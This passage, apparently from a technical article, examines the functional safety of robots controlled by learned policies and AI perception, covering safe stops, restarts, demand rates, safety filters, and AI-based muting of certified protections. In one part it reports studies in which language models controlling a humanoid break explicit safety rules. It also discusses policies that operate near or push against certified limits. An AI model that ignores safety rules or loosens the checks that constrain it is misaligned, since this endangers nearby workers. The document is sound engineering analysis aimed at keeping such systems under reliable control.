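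Agility calls this network an "always on" safety layer, which is not a performance level. If such a network carries out the category 1 stop, the PL d rating of Digit's safety controller does not extend to the network. The safety controller can request the stop, check that the robot slows down and cut the power after a time limit, but it can't keep the robot upright. If the network has crashed, cutting the power causes a fall, and leaving the power on allows uncontrolled movement. Even if the network is working, the safety controller will cut the power halfway through sitting down if that takes two seconds and the time limit is one.

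Two research teams have tried to predict when a humanoid can stop safely, which amounts to learning the states it can recover from. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) used a Unitree G1 that carried an object from a conveyor cart to another place. Its backup controller moves the robot into a standing posture without any information about its surroundings. The team recorded the real robot's movements and simulated a stop from many points along them. Stopping at about 35 per cent of the evenly sampled points led to a collision or fall. In the simulated trials, the legs typically stood still while the upper body hit something, so a humanoid that keeps its balance may still not stop safely.

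A network trained to recognise these points caught 94.1 per cent of the unsafe states in new recordings from the real robot and wrongly flagged 30 per cent of the safe ones. In simulation, a floor with more grip cut its accuracy on unsafe states from 88.8 to 74.7 per cent, because the feet stuck and the robot tipped over them.

Sun and colleagues' argument that the monitor can satisfy SIL 2 is unconvincing. It relies on a simulation in which a cautious setting caught more than 99 per cent of unsafe states. IEC 61508 allows a SIL 2 function to fail on up to one demand in a hundred only if the function has to act no more than once a year, and it also requires evidence about the hardware and the development process. The cautious setting also flagged 38 per cent of the safe states as unsafe.

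In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026) trained a network to stop the G1 from almost any movement. Two further networks estimate whether a stop will succeed. If either indicates at any of the last five control steps that the stop may fail, the robot goes limp in a damped fall. The stopping network succeeded from 96.4 per cent of 179,650 simulated starting states. In a separate simulated test, the two estimators approved 31 of the 797 stops that failed. They also rejected almost 10 per cent of the stops that would have worked, and each such rejection would make the robot fall unnecessarily.

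The team triggered stops on the real robot near the riskiest moment of five recorded movements. Stops during the hardest movement failed 28 times in 30, as the estimator had predicted, and stops during the easiest still failed 3 times. These counts are uncertain because the team did not record the robot's posture and inferred the falls from the estimators' own output.

Choosing between a stop and a softer fall improves on always attempting to stop, but neither result comes close to the reliability engineers expect of a safety function. Until a balance controller reaches that reliability, the robot needs a slow gait, a posture from which it can sit down quickly, and a barrier that keeps people out of the area where it could fall.

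### The status of ISO 25785-1

ISO is developing a safety standard for such machines, ISO 25785-1. It covers industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. They may have legs, wheels or another way of moving. According to the ISO proposal, existing standards leave a gap because ISO 10218 does not address the risks of mobility, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes self-balancing robots, and ISO 13482 does not address robots in industrial environments.

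The document was a working draft in June 2025. By June 2026 it was a committee draft, and consultation had begun. DIN, the German standards body, lists a parallel European project that began in January 2026. *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* (Automation World, July 2025) put completion within four years. Manufacturers therefore have no finished version to certify against.

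The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It does not cover loads such as molten metal and acids, which would make a fall especially dangerous. Part 2 will cover finished applications. According to Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* (2025), the leaders of the American delegation include employees of Agility and Boston Dynamics. They know the problem well, but their employers have a commercial interest in how strict the standard becomes.

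### Restarting after a stop

A stopped robot can become dangerous when it restarts. Someone may have reached in to clear a jam or pushed the arm aside to free a hand. If the policy's program resumes its old action chunk, the next setpoint will be for a position the arm has left. If the arm is 20 centimetres from that position and setpoints are 20 milliseconds apart, the first command would require a speed of 10 metres per second. Speed limits should catch that command, but the program should not send it.

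A safer restart has several steps:

1. A person checks that nobody is in the danger zone and that the load and tool are secure.
2. That person resets the stop from a place with a view of the whole zone. The reset permits movement but does not start it.
3. The program deletes all queued actions and reads the arm's actual position.
4. The person gives a separate start command.
5. The policy receives a new image, and the robot begins slowly.

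Rainbow Robotics has a similar requirement for its legged robot, which accepts no motion commands until someone has cleared the stop and reinitialised it. A humanoid on the floor is harder to restart safely because standing up is a large movement and the robot could fall again, so people have to move away before it starts to get up.

### Who chooses the exit state

Gill-Lakhowal recommends that engineers define exit states in advance, meaning the conditions a robot should end in when it loses permission to continue, and record who approved each one. Existing control standards such as PackML, for packaging machines, and ISA-88, for batch processes, may already define some, but engineers have to check that these cover every action. Losing permission is different from a fault or an immediate hazard. A robot whose work order has expired can put down its load before stopping, but one with a hand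 under its gripper has to respond immediately.

No single party knows enough to choose how the robot should exit a task safely. The manufacturer knows how the robot brakes or falls, the integrator knows the tool and the task, and the site operator knows where people stand. The integrator is in the best position to combine this knowledge in the risk assessment, with the site operator's agreement. The certified controller then needs a reliable signal to determine which exit applies, such as one from a safety-rated sensor that detects whether the gripper is loaded. If the controller relied on the learned policy's estimate of the task state, an error in that estimate could make it select the wrong exit.

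Gill-Lakhowal also suggests testing by withdrawing permission at random moments and comparing the result with the approved plan. If a dangerous phase lasts 0.2 seconds in a 10-second cycle, about six of 300 random tests would fall within it. If all 300 ended correctly, an engineer could conclude with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 1 per cent of stops go wrong in that task. These tests are useful for finding mistakes in the plan, but their results are far too weak to support a performance level.

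A policy that follows open-ended instructions may start a task that has no approved way to exit safely. Either the operator has to limit which tasks the robot accepts, or the integrator has to choose a gripper, tool and base that make it safe for the robot to stand still during any task it might start.

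## How a learned policy can strain the limits placed on it

The fifth premise depends on the policy as well as on the stop. The certified controller's response has to be safe from every state the policy can bring the robot into, but engineers design that response for certain states and a certain number of stops. A learned policy can bring the robot into states they didn't plan for and trigger more stops than they expected. Training for speed or an ordinary mistake is enough to cause this, without a component failure or anything resembling intent.

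### Working just below a limit

Developers want robots to finish quickly, so a policy trained or accelerated for speed may spend much of its time running the robot just below the speed limit.

Suppose the certified limit on tool speed is 250 millimetres per second and the policy commands 245. Vibration makes the measured speed vary around that value with a standard deviation of 2 millimetres per second. If the variation follows a normal distribution, 0.62 per cent of readings exceed the limit. At ten independent readings per second, that is about 220 an hour. At a commanded speed of 240, it would be about one every four days. These rates are rough because real speed errors tend to come in bursts, but they show that commanding a speed 2 per cent lower can make readings above the limit far less frequent.

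A policy that keeps the arm near its speed limit can make contacts more energetic than the risk assessment assumed, even if the arm never exceeds the limit. If the assessment assumed that most contacts would happen at half the permitted speed, a policy that always uses the full speed gives those contacts four times the assumed kinetic energy.

### Permitted moves that lead to a dead end

Suppose a policy has to take a bowl of soup out of a cabinet. It moves the empty gripper in through a narrow gap, with the wrist turned almost to its joint limit and the elbow a centimetre from a safety plane, and grasps the bowl. The controller permits each move. But the bowl doesn't fit through the gap, and every other way out would cross the plane, turn the wrist past its limit or tip the bowl. The arm could put the bowl back, but none of the training demonstrations shows this.

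Standing still breaks no limit, so the state counts as recoverable. Somebody still has to reach into the cabinet to free the arm.

Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, a paper from October, call this a safe dead end and argue that checking one move at a time can't prevent it. They derive an ideal weight for each move a that the policy might make next:

weight(a) = π(a) × e^(βR − λC) × Z(a)

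Here π(a) is the probability that the policy assigns to move a, R and C are the move's immediate reward and safety cost, and β and λ set how much these count. Z(a) accounts for what happens after the move. When β and λ are zero, it is the probability that the policy will go on to complete the task safely.

Suppose the policy assigns a probability of 0.7 to entering the cabinet through the gap and 0.3 to entering from the front, and both moves pass the immediate safety check. A rule based only on the next move would choose the gap. If Z is 0 for the gap and 0.5 for the front, multiplying each probability by its Z gives weights of 0 and 0.15, so the front is chosen instead. A Z of 0 applies only to this policy, since another controller might be able to put the bowl back.

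Nobody can calculate Z exactly while a robot is working, so the team built an approximation called VICS-G. VICS-G normally executes the policy's choice. If that choice repeats a move that has just failed or led to a collision, the software ranks it against the policy's 12 most likely moves by probability, predicted safety margin and a score based on recent results.

The team tested VICS-G on a simulated mobile robot in indoor scenes. For four of the six settings, the table lists the share of completed tasks, then the average safety cost per episode. The "next-move check" uses only probability and the immediate safety margin.

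| Task | Policy alone | Next-move check | VICS-G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object | 89%, cost 1.7 | 78%, cost 0.9 | 89%, cost 1.6 |
| Find an object | 78%, cost 8.0 | 68%, cost 0.9 | 76%, cost 3.4 |
| Fetch an object | 49%, cost 15.1 | 31%, cost 3.0 | 51%, cost 10.8 |
| Fetch, with a policy trained for safety | 57%, cost 3.5 | 37%, cost 1.7 | 56%, cost 3.0 |

Across all six settings, VICS-G lowered the cost by 1.9 to 57.5 per cent and kept the success rate within 2.5 percentage points of the policy's own. The next-move check lowered the cost much further, partly because its episodes ended sooner. Ending early may not be safer in a factory, because somebody then has to walk up to the robot, whereas in the simulator the episode is over.

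The argument about dead ends is convincing, but the experiments only partly support the remedy. VICS-G mostly reacts to moves that have already failed, so it can let the robot enter a dead end for the first time. It also relies on safety costs and target distances supplied by the simulator. Compared with a version that remembered failed moves but had no score for the future, VICS-G had a lower average cost in four of six settings. In one of the others, it had a higher cost and its success was 3 points lower. Another version simulated four possible futures for each of up to three moves, once per episode. It raised the share of tasks completed without any safety cost from 27.9 to 30.2 per cent.

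### Retrying into the same stop

In one episode that Nguyen and colleagues selected, the robot had to find an apple and kept trying to drive forward where it could not. The policy alone failed, with a safety cost of 23. With VICS-G, the robot stopped repeating the attempt and reached the apple with a safety cost of 11.

SmolVLA, for example, can get stuck in such a loop because its inputs (the current images, the joint readings and the instruction) do not show that the arm stopped in the same place a minute ago. After a reset, nearly the same inputs produce nearly the same commands. If a cup stands 2 centimetres beyond a safety plane and a program clears each stop and resumes after 20 seconds, the arm can run into the same limit 180 times an hour. The random noise from which the policy builds each action chunk adds some variety, but even if one attempt in 20 succeeded, the robot would fail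 an average of 19 times first.

Moving a robot back before its next attempt can work better than stopping it. *SafeLoop* (2026) compares responses to predicted hazards in 24 simulated tasks. Robots that stopped completed 56.3 per cent of the tasks, and robots that returned to an earlier state chosen for its low risk completed 59.6 per cent. Hazards to objects fell from 10.7 to 6.8 per cent, but hazards involving the robot's body rose slightly, from 4.7 to 5.2 per cent.

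### After an intervention

An intervention can push the arm into positions that no demonstration contains, as Hu and colleagues noticed with their filter. The policy then has to act on images and joint readings unlike any in its training data, a problem known as distribution shift.

*Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang et al., 2026) measured the effect on a real Franka arm. The arm had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer, with an obstacle directly in its path. The training demonstrations had included the same obstacles, but only beside the path. Without a filter, the arm hit the obstacle in all 20 runs of each task. Adding a control barrier function as a filter prevented every collision, but the learned policy, π0.5, then completed only one run in 20.

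The team then replaced 150 of the 200 demonstrations with more varied ones. Some followed curved or offset paths with no obstacle in the way, and others went over or around an obstacle.

| Task and policy | No filter | Filter | Filter, varied paths | Filter, practised detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponge, π0.5 | 30% | 5% | 65% | 75% |
| Drawer, π0.5 | 45% | 5% | 75% | 90% |
| Sponge, GR00T N1.5 | 35% | 40% | 75% | 75% |
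| Drawer, GR00T N1.5 | 70% | 40% | 70% | 90% |

The figures are shares of completed tasks, and every completed run without a filter included a collision. With only twenty runs, the percentages are rough, but a rise from 1 success to 13 is far too large to be due to chance.

A short proof supports the method by showing that if the varied demonstrations match the states the robot reaches under the filter more closely than the ordinary demonstrations do, then any mixture of the two also matches them more closely than the ordinary demonstrations alone. The proof assumes that the states under the filter are fixed, although they change with the policy, and it doesn't guarantee that the robot will succeed more often.

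Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, avoid putting the arm in positions unfamiliar to the policy. Their filter slows or stops the arm along the path the policy has planned, without ever deflecting it. The policy's inputs contain joint angles and images but no speeds, so slowing the arm changes them little. In a test where a real arm sorted blocks next to a person reaching for others, the arm completed 80 per cent of 30 runs with this filter and 43 per cent with a control barrier function.

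Braking can't get the arm past a stationary obstacle, so in the sponge task the arm would deadlock, waiting in front of the obstacle forever. Braking is therefore better suited to people, who move away, and deflection combined with varied training works better for stationary objects.

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) describes a safety filter that let a strong learned policy work without unnecessary overrides. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), success was lowest where the filter intervened most. The robot completed 40 to 54 per cent of one task with an intervention rate of about 18 per cent, but at most 2 per cent of another with a rate of about 70 per cent. The second task may have been harder, which would explain both the lower completion and the more frequent interventions.

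In *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), failed runs broke safety rules far more often than successful ones. An override that makes the policy fail may therefore lead to further overrides.

### From one demand a year to ten an hour

The demand rate is how often a safety function has to act. A well-tested conventional program might trip a limit once a year, perhaps when a part slips. A learned policy that trips a limit ten times an hour, around the clock, trips it 87,600 times a year.

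Ten demands an hour is not an extreme assumption. In the experiments of Römer and colleagues, every run without the filter broke the safety constraints at least once. Each sorting run took about half a minute, so a robot repeating them would produce more than 100 demands an hour. The constraints were strict and a person was always close, but many developers want to use learned policies in these conditions.

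Frequent stops wear out mechanical parts. Engineers rate such parts by their B10D value, which Lundteigen defines as the number of cycles until 10 per cent of the components have failed dangerously. The rate of dangerous failures is then about

λ = 0.1 × n / B10D

where n is the number of cycles per hour. Assume a brake with a B10D of 100,000 stops. At one stop a year, wear hardly matters. At ten an hour, the brake reaches its B10D value in 14 months, and λ is 10⁻⁵ per hour, ten times the upper limit for PL d. A second brake or frequent tests can compensate for this. It also helps to use stop category 2 for ordinary trips, because the motors then do the braking.

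A high demand rate also increases the expected harm when a safety function fails. Suppose the function that limits speed fails undetected at a rate of 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or 0.0016 times a year. On the conventional robot, a yearly test finds the failure after an average of six months, and in that time the program exceeds the limit an average of 0.5 times. This gives 0.0008 unprotected movements per year.

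Under the learned policy, the first unprotected movement comes within about six minutes of the safety function failing. If an operator notices the excessive speed after an eight-hour shift, the robot has already made 80 such movements. Given how often the safety function fails, the expected number is 0.13 per year. That is 160 times higher than before, although the safety function fails no more often. If each unprotected movement carries the same risk of injury, the expected harm is also 160 times higher.

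### Tests that cannot keep up

A high demand rate can also invalidate a performance level. In a single-channel Category 2 design, which the new ISO 10218 accepts for PL d, the automatic tests must run much more often than demands on the safety function occur.

According to the guide by Hauke and colleagues, from the research institute IFA, the 2015 edition of ISO 13849-1 requires the test rate to be at least 100 times the average demand rate, or 25 times as an exception. The chance that a demand arrives between a random failure and the next test is about 0.5 per cent with 100 tests per demand and about 2 per cent with 25.

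| | One demand a year | Ten demands an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Test interval at 100 tests per demand | 3.7 days | 3.6 seconds |
| Test interval at 25 tests per demand | 15 days | 14 seconds |

A processor can check its memory every few seconds without disturbing the work, but a brake or relay is harder to test because the test has to switch it. At 1,000 switching tests an hour, a part with a B10D of 100,000 cycles would reach that value in 100 hours. IFA adds that Category 2 can't be used if any component of the working channel can't be tested.

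The standard also lets the controller test the function at each demand instead of meeting the ratio, provided that it detects a fault and brings the machine to a safe state before the hazard arises. A two-channel design in Category 3 avoids the problem, because its tests only have to find the first fault before the second channel fails too. A designer who wants to leave out the second channel therefore needs a realistic estimate of the policy's demand rate.

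### Needless stops and bypassed safeguards

If a person needs two minutes to check and reset the robot after each trip, ten trips an hour mean 20 minutes of lost production. Someone will soon suggest raising the speed limit, moving the safety plane or letting a program reset the stops.

Studies of ordinary machinery suggest that people often give in to such pressure. For *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (2006), Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues questioned about 1,000 safety experts and investigated about 200 machines in detail. According to DGUV, the experts estimated that people had permanently or temporarily bypassed protective devices on at least 37 per cent of stationary industrial machines. One motive was to make the work simpler or faster.

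EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) describes a later German survey in which 840 safety specialists estimated that safeguards were still bypassed on more than a quarter of all machines, leading to about 10,000 injuries a year, some of them fatal. Both surveys collected experts' estimates, so the lower figure doesn't prove an improvement. DGUV's *Prevent the defeating of safeguards* reports that supervisors tolerated bypassing more often than expected, and that bypassing and accidents were more common where they did.

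A small British study, HSE's *Identifying the human factors associated with the defeating of interlocks*, found that managers and operators of computer-controlled machine tools regarded defeating interlocks as the norm. In *Understanding and preventing bypassing of safeguards on machinery through an assessment tool*, Haghighi (2020) collected 72 possible incentives for bypassing safeguards from the literature and grouped them under ergonomics, productivity, the machine and its safeguards, behaviour, and company climate. On two occasions, the engineer Franco Tomei (2012) reviewed machines made unusable by their protective devices.

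None of this research concerns learned policies or isolates needless stops as the cause of people defeating safeguards. But operators whose robot stops every six minutes have the same reason to defeat a safeguard, which is to get the work done faster. Robot software can also make this easy. Franka, for example, advises removing safety rules that block its research interface.

### Incidents on record

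There is little evidence that learned policies have caused harm in real workplaces. The experiments above took place in simulators and laboratories. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey, *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, that one error can spread through a long series of actions, but they introduce the danger with hypothetical cases, such as an industrial robot that disregards a safety zone. The lawsuit against Figure AI describes a specific event, the gash in a refrigerator door, but the company calls the plaintiff's claims false.

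Sparse records don't show that such events are rare, because a report that a robot struck someone may not mention what kind of software was in control or how often the robot had tripped a limit that week.

### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is a margin: ordinary software can keep the policy's commands slightly inside the certified limits, so that the certified controller seldom has to act. At a limit of 250 millimetres per second, a margin of 10 millimetres per second reduces the maximum speed by 4 per cent. Margins in space are more restrictive. A cubic workspace with sides of 60 centimetres loses 19 per cent of its volume if the robot must stay 2 centimetres from every face.

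Developers can also tell the policy about its limits. Adding a general safety reminder to the instruction brought only a small improvement in *SafeStage* (2026). Supplying the limits as numbers during training is more promising, but the policy will learn to ignore them unless the developer trains it on many different limits.

Training with interventions has the best evidence but requires more demonstrations. When Huang and colleagues collected 50 additional demonstrations instead of 150, success in the sponge task fell to 50 or 60 per cent, still far above 5 per cent. Some of the benefit carried over between tasks. Training on 100 detours from the sponge task and 100 ordinary drawer demonstrations raised success with the drawer from 5 to 65 per cent. The filter is still needed, because without it these policies avoided collisions in only 35 to 80 per cent of the sponge runs.

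Penalising a policy for each intervention has had mixed results. In *SAFTER* (2026), a navigation policy learned with the filter in place. Removing the penalty lowered its success rate from 98.8 to 95.6 per cent in surroundings similar to those in training, but raised it from 61.4 to 76.2 per cent in very different surroundings. A policy that has learned to avoid every correction may also avoid necessary detours.

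Logging is inexpensive and makes the other remedies possible. For each demand, the robot should store the time, the limit, the joint positions, the policy's version and the recent images. An engineer can then compare the actual demand rate with the one in the risk assessment, and investigators can see what led up to an accident. The images may show workers, so the company needs rules on who may view them and for how long.

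The controller can lock the robot out after repeated trips, such as three within ten minutes. If trips occur at random, ten an hour would usually cause a lockout within the first hour, while one a day would cause one about once in a century. The certified controller should do the counting, so that a fault in the policy's software can't reset the count. A lockout stops production until somebody has found the cause, which gives people a strong incentive to bypass it. It works only if the person with the reset key has the time and authority to change the task, the policy or the cell layout before restarting.

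## Letting AI perception relax the certified limits

When a robot keeps stopping in an empty cell, the obvious remedy is to let it run faster while nobody is near. This requires confirming that the area is clear, which a neural network can attempt from camera images where a laser scanner gives too many false alarms. A designer who relies on the network for this deliberately gives up the sixth premise of the safety argument, which is that nothing the AI computes can loosen the limits.

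### Adding caution and granting permission

An AI system adds caution if its output can only slow or stop the robot. It grants permission if its output lets the robot move faster, restart, or work with a protective function switched off.

The event monitor in *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (Grid Robotics, 2026) can slow or stop a robot if a person enters the workspace, without waiting for the slower model that plans the task. It runs alongside the robot's other software and may use a small vision-language model, fixed rules or both.

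*Tripwire* (2026) measures how much such a layer can help. A language model writes its own conditions for interrupting the robot's policy, for example when a person appears at the gripper in the wrist camera's image. The robot touched the person in 86 of 168 scenes with the policy alone, 66 with an agent that lacked these interrupts, and 32 with an agent that had them. In 40 of the scenes, the robot touched the person 9 times with GPT-6.1 Sol and 17 times with Claude Opus 5.5, which wrote about half as many interrupts.

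The system avoids more than half of the contacts, so it is well worth adding to certified limits. But it still touches somebody in 32 of 168 scenes, as the table shows, which would be unacceptable if it were the only protection.

| Fault in the AI | AI can only request a stop | AI can switch off a safety scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Misses a person | No early stop, but the scanner still stops the robot | Scanner stays off with a person present |
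| Detects a person late | Early stop comes late; the scanner is unaffected | Scanner comes back late |
| Detects a person who isn't there | Needless stop | Scanner stays on and the work slows down |
| Crashes | No early stop, but the scanner still works | Scanner stays off unless the permission expires |

The network becomes part of the safety function even if a certified processor makes the final decision. If the processor's rule is "switch the scanner off if the area is empty" and the network misses a person, the processor receives the message "empty" and applies its rule correctly. Its two channels agree and its self-tests pass. Its rating doesn't cover the network's error, because it covers only the step from the message to the decision.

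Muting is the automatic, temporary suspension of a safety function. A common example is a light curtain that lets pallets through on a conveyor, with extra sensors to distinguish a pallet from a person. ISO 13849-1 requires the parts that control muting to be reliable enough that muting does not reduce the safety of the function it suspends. If a scanner has to meet PL d, a network that mutes it also has to support PL d.

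PL d is a demanding target for person detection. It allows one dangerous failure in a million hours, so if one worker an hour walks into the area while the scanner is off, the network can miss at most one worker in a million. Showing this by testing alone is as impractical as it is for a learned policy. A network that missed one worker in a hundred would exceed the limit by a factor of 10,000, although most of those misses would injure nobody.

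### NVIDIA's external-camera blueprint

NVIDIA's open-source software, the Halos Outside-In Safety Blueprint, grants this kind of permission. "Outside-in" means cameras mounted in the building supplement the sensors on the vehicle. The blueprint's reference example is an autonomous forklift that loads trailers. Inside a trailer, the forklift's own sensors can falsely register the walls and cargo as obstacles, so it crawls or stops.

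The chain works as follows:

1. An AI program detects and tracks people and vehicles in the images from several cameras. It turns their positions into events, such as a worker entering the loading area or the forklift crossing a virtual line at the trailer's entrance.
2. A second program, the Safety AI Monitor, checks the images for blocked cameras, lost connections and scenes unlike the training data. If the lights go out or steam covers a lens, it raises an alert.
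3. The Safety Event Integrator merges events from the different cameras. It passes on only those above a confidence threshold and discards any that arrive too late.
4. The Safety Decision Maker, a small program on the chip's safety island, tracks whether the forklift is in the trailer and whether anyone is in the loading area. If the forklift is inside and the area is empty, it mutes the forklift's onboard protection. A worker's entry or an alert about the images restores it.

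Keeping the final logic small, running it on separate safety hardware, and restoring protection when the images deteriorate are all good design choices. According to NVIDIA, TÜV Rheinland has inspected the safety concept for this example. That inspection does not establish how often the detector misses someone in a particular warehouse.

### A missed worker

The forklift is in the trailer with its protection muted. A worker in white overalls walks past pallets wrapped in white film, and the detector fails to distinguish the worker from the pallets.

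The Safety AI Monitor raises no alert because the light is good, the lens is clean and the scene resembles the training data. It checks whether the images are suitable for the detector, not whether the detector's answer is correct. The Safety Event Integrator receives no event, so it has nothing to merge or test for age. The Safety Decision Maker still has the loading area recorded as empty, so it leaves the protection off, as designed. If the worker walks into the trailer behind the forklift, the forklift can reverse towards them without its onboard protection.

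The threshold and the age test can also cause a miss even when a camera detects the worker. If the camera reports a person with 40 per cent confidence and the threshold is 80 per cent, the integrator drops the event, although a 40 per cent chance of a person is reason enough to restore protection. Discarding a late event is equally risky if it reported a worker entering. Customers can change these rules, and they should make them asymmetric, so that weak or late evidence of a person restores protection and only strong, recent evidence of an empty area allows muting.

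Additional cameras help less than they would if their misses were independent, because the same network analyses every image and something like white overalls can cause it to miss a worker from more than one angle. Suppose each of two cameras misses one worker in 100. If the misses were independent, both cameras would miss one worker in 10,000. If a tenth of each camera's misses have a cause that affects both, they both miss about one in 900.

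The forklift's position comes from the same perception software. If the software loses track of the forklift as it leaves the trailer, the protection may stay off in the open loading area.

NVIDIA's documentation for the blueprint also lists a monitor for the container that runs the perception software. The monitor should detect a crash, but the network can miss a worker while the software is still running.

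Because a trailer has only one entrance, a certified light curtain across it could restore the forklift's protection whenever anything crosses, including the forklift on its way out. The curtain would not have to recognise what it detected. The forklift would still have to approach the entrance slowly, because somebody could be standing just outside. The cameras could still control when muting begins, but a worker they missed would be protected on entering the trailer.

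### Person detection on Digit

Agility Robotics plans to run person detection on the robot itself, using IGX Thor, so that the fifth generation of Digit can work without the barriers Digit has needed so far.

The detector replaces the barrier that used to keep people away, so if it misses someone, no barrier protects them. This makes the detector part of the safety function, even if it can never raise a speed limit and even though stopping, stepping back and sitting down all look like added caution. Whether an AI system only adds caution therefore depends partly on which safeguards the designer removed because of it.

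For the detector, Agility wants to measure how well its AI models perform, find out why they fail and manage the remaining risk. It also wants to monitor the robots in use, because a model's performance can decline when conditions change. NVIDIA says its inspection lab is checking Digit's safety-related software and AI components against IEC 61508, ISO 13849 and ISO/IEC TR 5469. Agility's account of the plan does not yet include the hardest evidence to produce, a miss rate and a performance level for the detector.

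### Gemini Robotics ER 2

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics ER 2 is a vision-language model that plans a robot's tasks and passes the movements to other models. Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that the model halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and resumes work by itself once the area is clear. They give no success rate for this demonstration.

Google did publish benchmark scores in a chart, which Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, transcribes:

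| Model | Human proximity, 1 m | Following safety instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 93.0% | 97.9% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 83.4% | 91.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.1% | 95.9% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 51.1% | 47.2% |

The improvement over ER 1.6, released months earlier, is large, but a score of 93 per cent still means 7 errors in 100 test cases. If only a tenth of those errors were missed people, the model would miss a person in 7 of every 1,000 cases, compared with one in a million in the muting example.

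Another problem is that the streaming version of ER 2 accepts one image per second, according to Utomo. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second can cover more than the benchmark's 1 metre between images.

In the demonstrated behaviour, resuming motion also carries a different risk from halting, because it permits movement rather than adding caution. If a worker crouches behind a table and the model classifies the area as clear, the robot starts moving again without anyone having checked. This is acceptable only if a certified function would still protect the worker.

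Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes a safe stop when someone comes too close as "a key requirement in collaborative safety standards". The standards do require this behaviour, but they also require the function that produces it to have a performance level, and Google claims none for ER 2.

Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* states that the company's feature for stopping the robot when people enter its working area "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The statement is about Gemini Robotics 1.5, an older model, so it does not automatically apply to ER 2, but Google has not replaced it with a stronger claim. Google's *Gemini Robotics ER*, the developer documentation for ER 2, still refers readers to the company's robotics safety page and makes users responsible for a safe environment around the robot.

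Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), prohibits users from using the models for safety-critical work, including in areas where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. A designer who used ER 2 to mute a scanner would violate the conditions of use.

Safety evidence applies to a specific model version, so the evidence for a certified function that relied on a cloud model could stop applying whenever the provider retired that version. Google shut down ER 1.6 on 31 August 2026, less than five months after its release.

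### The dispute over strict separation

NVIDIA argues that traditional safety methods were built for structured environments and no longer work as robots move out of cages. The forklift example supports part of this argument, because a forklift is almost useless if its scanner can't distinguish a trailer wall from an obstacle. Nor can anyone fence off every place where a mobile robot is supposed to work.

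The best reply is that needing a detector doesn't make it reliable. A site can often restore enough structure to use a conventional safeguard, such as the light curtain at the trailer's entrance. Where it can't, the robot can move slowly enough that any contact stays within the permitted force. Both options require extra money or time, which is more a commercial objection than a safety one.

By contrast, Daniele Pucci, who runs the Italian humanoid maker Generative Bionics, distinguishes a machine that is "clever on average" from one that is "safe in the worst case". His company combines AI and touch-sensitive skin with independent safety-critical controls, according to Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026). Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) point out in *What "Safe Robot" Means* that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99 per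 cent of the time makes 100 mistakes a day.

An average detection rate can also hide a group of workers whom the system rarely detects. A detector that finds 99 per cent of workers may miss a man in white overalls on every shift, and may miss others dressed like him at every site with the same software version.

Language models can break safety rules even when the rules are explicit. In *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus (2026) gave four language models written safety rules for a humanoid, such as stopping when a person is closer than half a metre. They fed the models artificial sensor readings in 40 sessions of 100 commands. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash committed few or no violations, but GPT-4o mini committed up to 13 in a session. Shortening the conversation history, which saves money, raised GPT-4o mini's average from 3.8 violations to 7.2.

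These models are older and mostly small, so the counts are weak evidence about the best current ones. But the test shows that a change with no apparent connection to safety can double the number of violations. Bajrami and colleagues recommend simple programmed monitors for limits with a clear threshold. They would use language models only for judgements that are hard to program, such as not handing someone a knife blade-first.

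The paper's own design also shows how easily a safety rule can come to depend on perception. Its two distance rules use camera measurements, so they depend on the camera's accuracy. The paper argues that no rule does, because the robot stops if the camera disconnects. But if the camera stays connected and measures a person at 1.2 metres who is really 0.4 metres away, neither rule takes effect.

One argument against strict separation is that conventional safeguards can also fail to protect people. A PL d rating permits some rate of failure, a scanner doesn't detect an arm above its scanning plane, and people bypass safeguards that stop the work too often. If the realistic alternative to AI-controlled muting is a scanner that someone has taped over, the network may well prevent injuries.

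That comparison justifies testing AI in this role, but it doesn't supply a miss rate. *ARC* (2026) makes a similar point about ASIMOV-Agentic, Google DeepMind's new benchmark for whether a model refuses unsafe actions and asks for help. The benchmark tests the model's behaviour but doesn't certify the whole system or settle what a robot may do at a particular site. On present evidence, strict separation is the sounder rule for muting and automatic restarts. There is little reason to wait for a certificate before letting AI slow or stop a robot early, provided nobody removes a safeguard in exchange and the robot can stop safely.

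### Standards and the Machinery Regulation

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, classifies AI by its role in relation to a safety function. Level A1 is for AI that can make decisions within the safety function. Level C is for AI outside the safety function that can still affect it indirectly, and level D is for AI that is separated enough that it cannot affect it. A learned policy that trips the limits more often than expected fits level C. The person detectors on Digit and above the loading area fit level A1.

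The report offers guidance and sets no requirements. ISO/IEC TS 22440 is meant to add them, but in June 2026 NVIDIA still described it as upcoming. NVIDIA leads the work on it and Agility contributes, so companies with a commercial interest in the rules are helping to write them, as with ISO 25785-1.

The EU Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027. It requires an outside body to assess safety components and systems built into machines if they ensure safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Following harmonised standards doesn't exempt a manufacturer from this assessment. A network that mutes a forklift's protection could fall within this category, but a learned policy that performs no safety function is outside it.

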